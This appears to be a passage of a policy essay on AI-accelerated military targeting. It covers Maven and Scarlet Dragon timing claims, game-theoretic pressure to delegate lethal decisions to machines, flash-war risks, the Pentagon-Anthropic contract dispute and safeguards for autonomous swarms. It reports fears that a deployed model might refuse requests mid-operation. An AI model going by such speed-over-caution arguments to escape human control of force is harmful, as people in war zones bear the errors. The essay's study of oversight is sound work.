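The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice, developed Maven for artillery through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in December 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a commercial satellite image, and the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. According to figures from Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than twelve hours, in that exercise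 and less than one minute by August 2024.

That is more than 700 times faster, but the baseline exaggerates the gain. The 743 minutes were the corps's first attempt with a new system, not the time an experienced staff needed with the old methods. Three months earlier, at Project Convergence, the Army had put its starting point at 20 minutes. Cogbill's description of the exercise in MeriTalk (2024) suggests that the time was measured from the arrival of the data until the shooter received the target. If so, it excludes the weapon's flight, and it is unclear how much of the approval it includes. The target, an inflatable tank in the open, was also not concealed.

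Scarlet Dragon's other well-known result is about staffing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study gives no timings, error rates or numbers of targets, so readers cannot tell exactly what "matched" means. It also compares an exercise with a real war. Soldiers said that changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

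Even if the number of staff really fell by a factor of ten rather than a hundred, the saving in labour would be very large. But it would not necessarily save time, because 20 people could in principle take just as long over each target as 2,000 did.

The case for saving seconds is strongest in counterfire, the attempt to destroy enemy guns and rocket launchers. Radar can calculate almost at once where a shell came from, but the gun's crew will soon drive away. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) gives the example of a target 50 kilometres from a rocket launcher. The rocket needs about a minute to get there. Checking the detection, making sure the strike does not endanger friendly forces, approving it and sending the order take another one to two minutes at best. This timeline covers everything from detection to impact, so it is more complete than those from Project Convergence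 and Scarlet Dragon, but it is an illustration rather than a trial of what AI achieved.

Clearing airspace can greatly delay counterfire. Before staff fire a rocket through crowded airspace, they have to find out what else is flying there, and that information may be scattered across several systems that people update by hand. The US military is developing a program called ASTARTE to build a live picture of the airspace and warn firing units of conflicts. Even with faster clearance, counterfire radar would still show only where the gun was when it fired, not what is beside it or whether it has moved.

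Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that, in operational use, a single targeting cell can now go from detection to strike within minutes instead of hours. This is a second-hand summary with no sample or defined baseline. The claim is believable for a weapon already within range, but it cannot support a precise estimate.

### Why the whole sequence speeds up less than its parts

The tank battalion that planned faster but still had to refuel is one case of a general rule, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

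total gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that automation affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from detection to impact, and decisions account for 30 per cent of that, or 18 minutes. If software makes the decisions 100 times faster, the 18 minutes shrink to about 11 seconds. Preparing weapons and flying aircraft still take the other 42 minutes, so the whole strike is only about 1.4 times faster. Even instantaneous decisions would barely improve on this. If decisions take up a share p of the original time, eliminating them makes the strike 1/(1 − p) times faster, which is 1.43 here.

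If decisions take up 95 per cent of the hour, the same software cuts the whole sequence to about three and a half minutes, making it nearly 17 times faster. A loaded gun within range of its target is closer to this case, while an aircraft that has to take off and fly for half an hour is closer to the other.

Applying the formula to the exercise results gives a smaller speedup. Suppose the shell at Project Convergence was in the air for 90 seconds, a guess but a reasonable one at 40 kilometres. Adding the flight time to both figures gives 21 and a half minutes before and 110 seconds after. The speedup falls from 60-fold to about 12-fold, which is still impressive. In the counterfire example, making two minutes of staff work 100 times faster would cut the total from three minutes to just over one, an almost threefold speedup.

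A small gain in speed can still decide the outcome when there is a deadline. If the enemy gun drives off after two and a half minutes, a rocket that arrives within two minutes hits it, while one that takes three minutes hits an empty field. Arriving after one minute would not destroy the gun any more thoroughly, although it might stop the crew from firing again. These differences matter little in an attack on a bridge, because a bridge does not move.

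Real kill chains depart from the formula in two ways. First, the formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but staff already do some of them at the same time. The Department of Defense reports that in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon 26-1, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher on to a transport aircraft and deploying it while receiving targeting data from Maven. If loading the launcher takes longer than receiving the data, speeding up the data saves no time. Second, the formula assumes that automation leaves the remaining work unchanged, but a program that flags many false targets gives analysts more to check and so lengthens the human part of the sequence.

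### Many targets and one fleeting target

Claims about Maven often count targets per day instead of minutes per target. GZERO Media (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, gives about 1,000 targets a day before the system included language models and 5,000 afterwards. A higher daily total does not show that any single strike happened sooner. A headquarters that hired five times as many analysts might process five times as many targets, even if each target took as long as before.

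Officers can share the work of review, as with the swarm of 1,000 targets. A load of 1,000 targets a day is realistic, since American forces struck more than that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. If each target needs 30 minutes of one person's time, the review takes 500 person-hours a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A military that once put 2,000 people into a targeting cell has enough staff for that.

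Reviewing 5,000 targets a day to the same standard takes about 313 people. If the commander keeps only the original 63, each target gets six minutes. Review then becomes superficial because of a staffing decision, not because of the enemy's speed. GZERO Media reports Manson's concern that the ability to verify and cross-check is already eroding in this way as the process behind each decision gets faster.

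Probasco describes an Army goal for Scarlet Dragon of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Twenty people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds per decision. If each review took half an hour, 500 people would have to work at once. Many of the dismissals may be easy, which makes the goal more plausible, but it leaves little time for difficult cases.

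Sharing the caseload among more reviewers creates difficulties. Reviewers need training, they may judge similar cases differently, and usually only a few officers have the authority to approve a strike. Someone also has to notice when two approved strikes interfere with each other. A government that wanted careful review could manage these difficulties, so heavy caseloads are weak evidence that combat has become too fast for people.

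The case of a single fleeting target directly supports the thesis. If a truck will reach the trees in four minutes and the nearest missile needs three to arrive, there is one minute to decide, and having 63 analysts does not make it longer. An intelligence analyst, a lawyer and an airspace controller can work at the same time, but the decision has to wait for the slowest of them, and someone still has to weigh their answers together. A machine that decides in one second saves time that extra staff cannot. Moving the weapon closer would also leave more time. If an armed drone were already overhead and its missile needed only 20 seconds to reach the truck, the same people would have more than three and a half minutes to decide.

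## Why rivals might remove humans to keep up

Armed forces can give people more time to decide, for example by moving a drone closer to its target. The competitive argument is that they will be afraid to rely on these methods, because an opponent might let machines decide and their own officers would then be too slow. That fear could lead a government to let machines make its combat decisions even if it does not want to.

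### The fear of being slower

In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill but that other countries might, according to the NZ Herald. He thought authoritarian governments might prefer autonomous weapons because a handful of leaders could control them directly. Work allowed one exception to American restraint, for things that happen faster than a person can react. That exception can expand, because if an opponent's machines speed up another part of the fighting, people may become too slow for that part too.

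Work's guess about authoritarian governments is open to doubt, since Kania found that the Chinese habit of central control could also make generals unwilling to trust a machine. In a conversation with Scharre published by the think tank CNAS (2020), Work said that operators' lack of trust in machines was one obstacle to delegation on the American side too. Scharre's prediction that militaries would have to copy a successful swarm rests on the fear of being slower, as does Lacey's claim that any force with humans in or on the loop will lose.

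A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that software can shorten observation and orientation almost to nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent who removes the person could be faster by orders of magnitude. The essay applies this argument only to certain decisions, starting with cyberwarfare, where figures support it. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year in about 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who waits for someone to review every repair may well be too late.

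The essay has no comparable figures for physical combat. Its author asserts that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but offers no evidence about their weapons. The essay is stronger on the quality of human review. An officer who cannot examine the intelligence behind a target can still catch obvious errors, but under pressure will often just approve it. Review then delays the force while adding little safety. The force can slow down enough for officers to examine the intelligence, which a commander who fears a faster enemy will find hard, or it can admit that the machine is deciding and design its controls accordingly.

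Official American policy encourages this fear. In its AI strategy, signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The strategy tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is roughly how well an AI system does what people intend). The Pentagon must deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any testing or contracting rule that the law does not require. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said, in remarks published by Air University, that "speed wins; speed dominates". In June a presidential memorandum extended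 the priority on speed to intelligence agencies, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

Most of this concerns how quickly the Pentagon adopts software, not how quickly an officer approves a strike. The strategy does not mention human approval of strikes, so it is not an order to remove anyone from the loop. It does show that American leaders will accept more accidents to stay ahead. How many more they should accept depends on how valuable speed is.

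### A game of two rivals

Suppose two powers each choose whether to keep people in their combat decisions or delegate those decisions to machines. If both keep people, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains *v*, the value of being faster, but loses *c* through accidents such as firing on its own troops. The slower side loses *v*. If both delegate, neither is faster and each loses *k*, which is at least as large as *c* because two automated forces can also provoke each other.

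| | B keeps people | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −*v*, B: *v* − *c* |
| **A delegates** | A: *v* − *c*, B: −*v* | A: −*k*, B: −*k* |

If its opponent keeps people in control, A gains by delegating decisions to machines when *v* is larger than *c*. If its opponent has delegated, A loses *v* by keeping people in control or *k* by delegating, so it should delegate when *v* is larger than *k*.

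If *v* is 10, *c* is 2 and *k* is 6, delegating is better whatever the opponent does. A side that delegates gets 8 rather than 0 if the opponent keeps people, and −6 rather than −10 if the opponent also delegates. Both sides therefore delegate and get −6, although both would have had 0 if they had kept people. The competitive argument describes this situation, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose speed is worth only 4. If the opponent keeps people, A still does better to delegate, gaining 2 rather than 0. But if the opponent delegates, A does better to keep people and lose 4 than to delegate too and lose 6. Game theorists call this chicken. Here, fear that a rival will delegate is a reason to hold back, and a government that is sure its rival will delegate should do so. With these numbers, a government should delegate only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to delegate.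 The general threshold is (*v* − *c*)/(*k* − *c*). The danger is that each side hurries to delegate first to make the other hold back, or that both delegate because each wrongly expects the other not to.

If speed is worth only 1, less than the accidents cost, neither side delegates, whatever it expects of the other.

The competitive argument therefore works only if speed is worth more than the damage two automated forces would do by interacting. Only the speed gained by removing people counts, because a force that keeps them can still use AI to find targets and rank weapons. That gain is trivial for a drone with a long flight ahead of it, but may be decisive against a truck that is about to disappear. Two governments can be in a prisoner's dilemma over defending ships and have no reason to delegate the bombing of bridges to machines, so the game does not support the claim that delegation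 must spread from one to the other.

Governments also have to act on guesses about *k*, because nobody has seen two largely autonomous forces fight. Companies that sell military AI have an interest in a high estimate of *v*. If two governments both overestimate the value of speed, they could enter an arms race that neither needed.

### Flash war and the Flash Crash

The main reason to think *k* could be much larger than *c* is the possibility of a flash war, in which automated systems react to one another and escalate a conflict before people can intervene. The usual comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour.

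The two main American market regulators published a joint account of it that September. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though the market had not absorbed the contracts already sold. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

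At 2:45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover because many trading firms had paused their own systems, leaving few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

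In a 2017 article on autonomous weapons and strategic stability, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer described two swarms of such weapons facing each other at short range. Each could destroy much of the other by firing first, so their programmers have reason to make them respond at the earliest sign of attack. If a sensor mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, one swarm would fire and the other would fire back, starting a battle that neither government chose.

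Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) focuses more on what people do before a war. Leaders who believe they could lose a war at machine speed have a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to hand more decisions to machines in preparation for one. This fear can make war more likely even if no machine malfunctions.

A flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash. The exchange could halt everyone at once because every trader in the contract depended on its computers. Two armies have no shared authority that can halt them both, and a force that pauses alone may be destroyed while it waits. A government also cannot undo a missile strike the way trades were cancelled after the crash. Deception is far more common in war too, although it also occurred in the market. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sham orders that day.

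Physical differences between trading and combat make a flash war less likely. A trade takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing, so computers can make thousands before anyone notices. A drone has to be within range, fly to its target and carry a warhead that it can use only once. If two forces are 300 kilometres apart, their commanders may have many minutes to call off the second exchange of fire, even if they failed to stop the first. The comparison with the Flash Crash is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks and for forces that are very close together. No war has yet escalated this way, so direct evidence is limited to wargames.

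### Whether restraint can be agreed or verified

If both sides would be worse off after delegating, they have a reason to agree not to do it, but neither can easily check whether the other has delegated. Horowitz points out that a weapon's autonomy depends largely on its software. The same drone could wait for a pilot's command one day and choose its own target the next, and no military will let a rival read its code. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by the student Anisha Mohammed in Oxford Political Review, adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, which already put pressure on human judgment.

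Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each military would keep a secure record of every engagement, including evidence that a person had authorised it, and give inspectors a short code computed from that record. Inspectors could later ask to see the records of suspicious attacks and use the codes to check that nobody had altered them. The records might show that an officer had approved past strikes, but they could not prevent a military from switching to software that doesn't require human approval.

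Slow verification may still be enough if the rivals expect a long relationship. Suppose they play the first version of the game once a year. A government that secretly delegates gains 8 a year until its rival finds out, and then both lose 6 a year. If the rival finds out after one year, the losses cancel the cheating government's gain within two more years. If detection takes five years, cancelling the gain takes almost seven. But a government that expects to win a short war before the losses begin has little reason to care about them, so the belief that the opening battles will be decisive makes an agreement much harder to reach.

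Mohammed favours more modest measures. Rivals could explain their doctrine to each other, keep lines of communication open in a crisis and assure each other that people retain authority over force. Each government could also slow itself down, for example by requiring human review of any decision that might widen the war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify the other's compliance, but neither has much reason to cheat, since saving a few seconds matters very little compared with the risk of an accidental nuclear war. The agreement shows that restraint is possible in the easy case, where *v* is smaller than *c*.

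In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that American law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions. She concedes that the delay would put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia had none. For most strikes the disadvantage would be trivial, because the weapon takes minutes to arrive, so the United States could adopt the rule without waiting for other countries.

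It is less clear whether five seconds would achieve much. Viteznik relies mainly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. These drivers need at least three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of the situation, and they keep improving until about seven. Judging whether a blurred vehicle is an ambulance differs from looking up at a road. She also mentions an American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Its crew had less than ten seconds, which she accepts was too short for a trained operator to overrule the machine.

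### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Fear of falling behind also affects the companies that supply military AI. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The January strategy then told officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every AI contract.

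Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave its side in a podcast that SecurityWeek covered in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Michael wanted a dependable partner for work on swarms and other autonomous machines, which rivals such as China could also build. In his main example, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, and a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, while an automatic interception in space would carry little risk. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for this case and for a drone swarm, but he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Fortune (2026) reported that he also recalled being alarmed that the Pentagon depended on a single supplier whose model might refuse a request during a fight.

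Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading AI systems were too unreliable to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Neither man rejected the competitive argument outright. Michael chose cases in which speed matters a lot and mistakes do little harm, while Amodei thought mistakes would still do too much harm in general. They also disagreed about who should make that judgment.

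They also disagreed about delay. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If a missile were 90 seconds away, the call could take all the time left to respond. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account of the talks. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that the company had ever wanted a part in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict those decisions beyond its usage policies. An exception written into the contract beforehand would have avoided the delay, but Michael's objection that he could not foresee every case would still apply.

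The dispute was more about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do in future than about what it was already doing. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in such weapons.

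Anthropic nevertheless came under heavy pressure. On 24 February Hegseth told its representatives that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. He gave them three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply it. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth made the designation. According to Michael, its competitors had accepted the terms. A company that refuses such terms can lose a great deal of business without keeping the technology from the military, because a competitor will provide it.

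Anthropic and the government have each won in court so far. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation. The California court had found that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. That finding addresses the fear of sabotage from outside, but a model could still refuse a request because of its training, and the Pentagon would have to discover this when testing the model before deployment.

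Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The company argues that the September ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

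## Human decisions made before the fighting starts

A common reply to the hyperwar thesis is that fast machines move human decisions earlier but do not abolish them. An officer decides in advance when a weapon may fire, and the weapon applies those conditions within a fraction of a second. But commanders cannot foresee every case when they write a weapon's instructions. Michael told Anthropic that he had the same problem when writing a contract.

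Military decisions have long taken effect well after they were made. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 80 minutes to reach a bridge 1,200 kilometres away, but an officer still made the decision to attack that bridge. An officer who launches a swarm to hunt missile launchers in a valley chooses only a description of the targets, and the software determines which objects fit it. How much the officer has decided depends on how tightly the conditions limit the software's choice.

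### The conditions a commander can set

Suppose a commander sends twenty armed drones into a valley because launchers there are firing at a port. The order states the commander's intent, which is the purpose of the mission and what would count as success. A human subordinate who knows the intent can abandon the plan when it stops making sense. If the launchers have moved to the next valley, a lieutenant who knows the aim is to protect the port will report the move or follow them. Programmers have to give software the purpose in a form it can measure. If they score the swarm by the number of launchers it hits, it may use its warheads on launchers that have run out of missiles.

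Rules of engagement set out when force is permitted. Some are easy to program, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital whose position is known. A rule that permits fire only at people who show hostile intent is much harder, because soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context.

The commander can also restrict the swarm to attacking launchers in the valley for forty minutes. Limits on target type work best when the target has a signature that little else shares. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar emitters, as Just Security notes, and very few civilian vehicles carry anything resembling an air-defence radar. Limits on area and duration still work even when the recognition software is wrong. Twenty drones with one warhead each can make at most twenty attacks, all within the valley and the forty minutes, so the commander can estimate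 the worst case before launch.

A confidence threshold is the score an object must reach before the weapon may attack it. Unlike a boundary on a map, the threshold is only as reliable as the software that produces the score.

Finally, the commander needs to decide what the weapon should do when it cannot check a condition, perhaps because the radio link has failed or two sensors give conflicting readings. The cautious default is to hold fire. The American company Anduril reportedly runs its Altius drone this way. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. However, an enemy can then prevent attacks by jamming the link. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) therefore treats lost communications as the strongest case for letting weapons act alone, though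 it notes that nobody can then recall them.

### White's "predict-act" model

In *Untying the OODA Loop* (9 November 2026), Sam White expects conditions set in advance to replace decisions made in the moment across much of warfare. White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the U.S. Army War College, argues that Boyd's OODA loop is shrinking in three stages.

In the first, observation and orientation merge into "recognition". The F-35 fighter combines input from its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor, and an Army headset lays maps, drone video and thermal markers over a soldier's view. Maven does something similar for a headquarters. A person still decides and acts, but starts from a picture that software has assembled.

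Recognition is followed by anticipation, in which software projects several possible futures so that a force can prepare for them. White's examples include the X-62A, an experimental jet. AI flew it against human pilots and could position it by anticipating their manoeuvres. He also mentions systems that analyse past movements, supply routes and terrain to forecast where an enemy will set up defences days later.

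In the last stage, anticipation and decision merge into prediction. The software calculates a single best outcome and gives it a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold that somebody set earlier, the system acts without further human approval. White notes that weather models also attach probabilities to their forecasts, so only the automatic trigger is new.

This changes the purpose of the cycle as well as its length. Boyd wanted a force to act faster than its opponent could follow, whereas a predict-act force tries to act before the opponent has moved. It may do this without understanding why the opponent would move. For example, a system might attack a retreating column of vehicles because similar columns had preceded assaults.

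White writes that predict-act is already in service, but his examples are narrow. They include the automatic defences that nearly everyone accepts and Ukrainian attack drones that guide themselves through the last part of their flight when jammed, usually after a pilot has chosen the target. For whole campaigns, his evidence is software that proposes courses of action with confidence levels. This software only supports human decisions unless someone sets it to act on its own proposals. The first two stages are much better documented than the third.

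White fears that an enemy could feed false data to such a system and provoke a predictable response, or that two systems could set each other off in a flash war. He proposes several safeguards:

- Circuit breakers and filters would warn commanders of possible deception.
- The system's automatic responses would include defensive and standby postures, so that uncertainty led to restraint.
- Commanders would demand near-certainty in a crisis short of war and accept lower scores in a fast defensive fight.
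- Specialist teams would try to fool their own side's AI before the enemy did.
- Staff would face random audits in which they had to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

The restrained default is probably the most dependable of these, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the deception. A filter has to catch what the main model missed, and a clever enemy will try to fool both.

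A reader who commented beneath the article objected that White reduces Boyd's orientation to fusing data. The commenter argued that the picture on the F-35 pilot's visor is only better-curated observation, while orientation is the continuous work of judging what the picture means and discarding a mental model that no longer fits. White also likens recognition to what the psychologist Gary Klein found in experienced leaders, who match a situation to a familiar pattern without comparing options. The commenter replied that Klein's leaders also notice when something they expected is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and work out a causal story.

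The objection is right about Boyd, whose diagram shows orientation guiding where people look. The commenter also pointed out that a confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people fixed months or years before. Engineers have therefore made part of the decision before a commander chooses any threshold, and safeguards that only filter the output do not change that part. White's specialist teams would test some of those earlier choices, so the objection weakens his reading of Boyd more than his list of safeguards.

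### Why one threshold gives different results

Suppose the drones' sensors detect 1,000 objects in the valley, of which 20 are launchers. At the commander's chosen threshold, the classifier (the software that sorts objects into types) correctly flags 95 per cent of the launchers, which is 19. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980 objects, which is about 20 lorries, tractors and sheds. About half of the flagged objects are therefore harmless, because there are 49 harmless objects for every launcher.

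If artillery then destroys 18 of the launchers, the classifier will flag about 20 harmless objects for every two launchers, even though it works as well as before and nobody has changed the threshold. If the enemy instead brought in many more launchers, a much larger share of the objects flagged at the same threshold would be launchers.

| Real targets | Other objects | Targets flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
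|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 2 | 980 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |
| 200 | 800 | 190 | 16 | 92% |

The general formula is:

share correct = *tr* / (*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the fraction of objects that are real targets, *t* is the fraction of targets the classifier correctly identifies, and *f* is the fraction of other objects it wrongly flags as targets.

A confidence score has the same weakness. Suppose a score of 90 per cent is accurate when there are 20 launchers among the 980 other objects. The odds that an object with that score is a launcher are nine to one. When only two launchers remain, the odds fall tenfold to 0.9 to one, a probability of about 47 per cent, but the screen still shows 90 per cent unless somebody has updated the software's assumptions.

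This arithmetic supports White's advice to demand higher scores in a crisis, when real attacks are rarer than in open war and a larger share of the alarms will therefore be false. But a higher threshold also misses more launchers. If a stricter setting catches 70 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other objects, it will find 14 launchers in the original valley and raise one false alarm. The other six launchers can go on firing at the port. To choose well between the two settings, the commander needs to know roughly how many launchers are left, which people are often unsure of in battle.

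A longer search also gives the weapon more chances to make a mistake, which is a good reason to limit how long the search lasts. If the drones examine the 980 harmless objects ten times and the errors are independent, the classifier will wrongly flag about 180 of them at least once. The true number would probably be lower, because a classifier that wrongly flags an odd-looking tractor once is likely to do so every time. All these figures assume constant error rates, and classifiers usually get worse in unfamiliar conditions.

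### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 permits delegation in advance, but its central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require anyone to control a weapon continuously, but the Department of Defense says the people who authorise or operate one must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

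The most relevant rule for a swarm in a valley is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The weapon must also work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

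A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe current practice, since as of July Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. But it overstates the directive, which does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets.

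The update that the president ordered in June was due by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out a drone that hunts for targets after losing its radio link. The Pentagon may well choose a looser one, because the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

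Congress has considered firmer rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's bill would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover some of the decision support the directive now leaves out. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons but would like Congress to put the human decision to use force into law. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put such protections in the annual defence bill, in *Congress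 Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### When the situation outruns the decision

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, but it does not explain whether the individual tanks still count as that group. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible if the swarm hunts the tanks down and breaks the law of war.

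A rough calculation shows how quickly such an approval becomes outdated. Suppose there are ten tanks, which can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction. After five minutes they could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If there is also one other vehicle per square kilometre, the classifier from the valley would wrongly flag about one vehicle in every two or three searches of the smaller area, and about six in each search of the larger one. A delay four times as long therefore produces about sixteen times as many expected false alarms.

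Elapsed time alone is therefore a poor test of control. An approval to attack a bridge may remain sound for hours because the bridge doesn't move, although refugees could start to cross it. The approval of the tank attack was doubtful after 20 minutes. An earlier decision still counts as control if the facts that justified it still hold, or if the weapon can detect that they have changed and stop. A drone can easily detect that it has left the valley, but detecting that a crew is trying to surrender is much harder. It also cannot receive news that the two governments have just agreed a ceasefire if nobody can reach it by radio.

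During a long flight, the situation can change after an officer approves the attack, but the officer also has time to review the approval. Someone could look at new pictures of the tanks after 15 minutes and confirm the attack, narrow the search area or call the swarm back. If the flight takes only 20 seconds, nobody may have time for a second look, but the situation also has less time to change. Delegating decisions in advance is therefore most troubling when a weapon operates for a long time without communications, or when one approval covers a long series of attacks.

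Ground combat can last much longer than either flight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons by recalling a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. When his account begins, his Ranger platoon has been fighting for twenty hours and has seven still to go. Any instructions a commander had given a machine before the platoon arrived would have been almost a day old by then. Soldiers on the spot also shoot the wrong people, as Ramos admits in his title, so the fair comparison is between exhausted soldiers who can still change their minds and a machine that follows old instructions without tiring.

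The reply is weakest for whole campaigns. Lacey's commander would write the last order before the war began, and machines would apply it to losses, opportunities and enemy tricks that nobody had imagined. An order of tens of thousands of pages might cover many cases, but in the rest the machines would have to decide what the commander would have wanted. If the commander could review the order every evening, people would still be directing the campaign, even if machines made every tactical decision during the day.

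## Friction and bad data as limits on fast decisions

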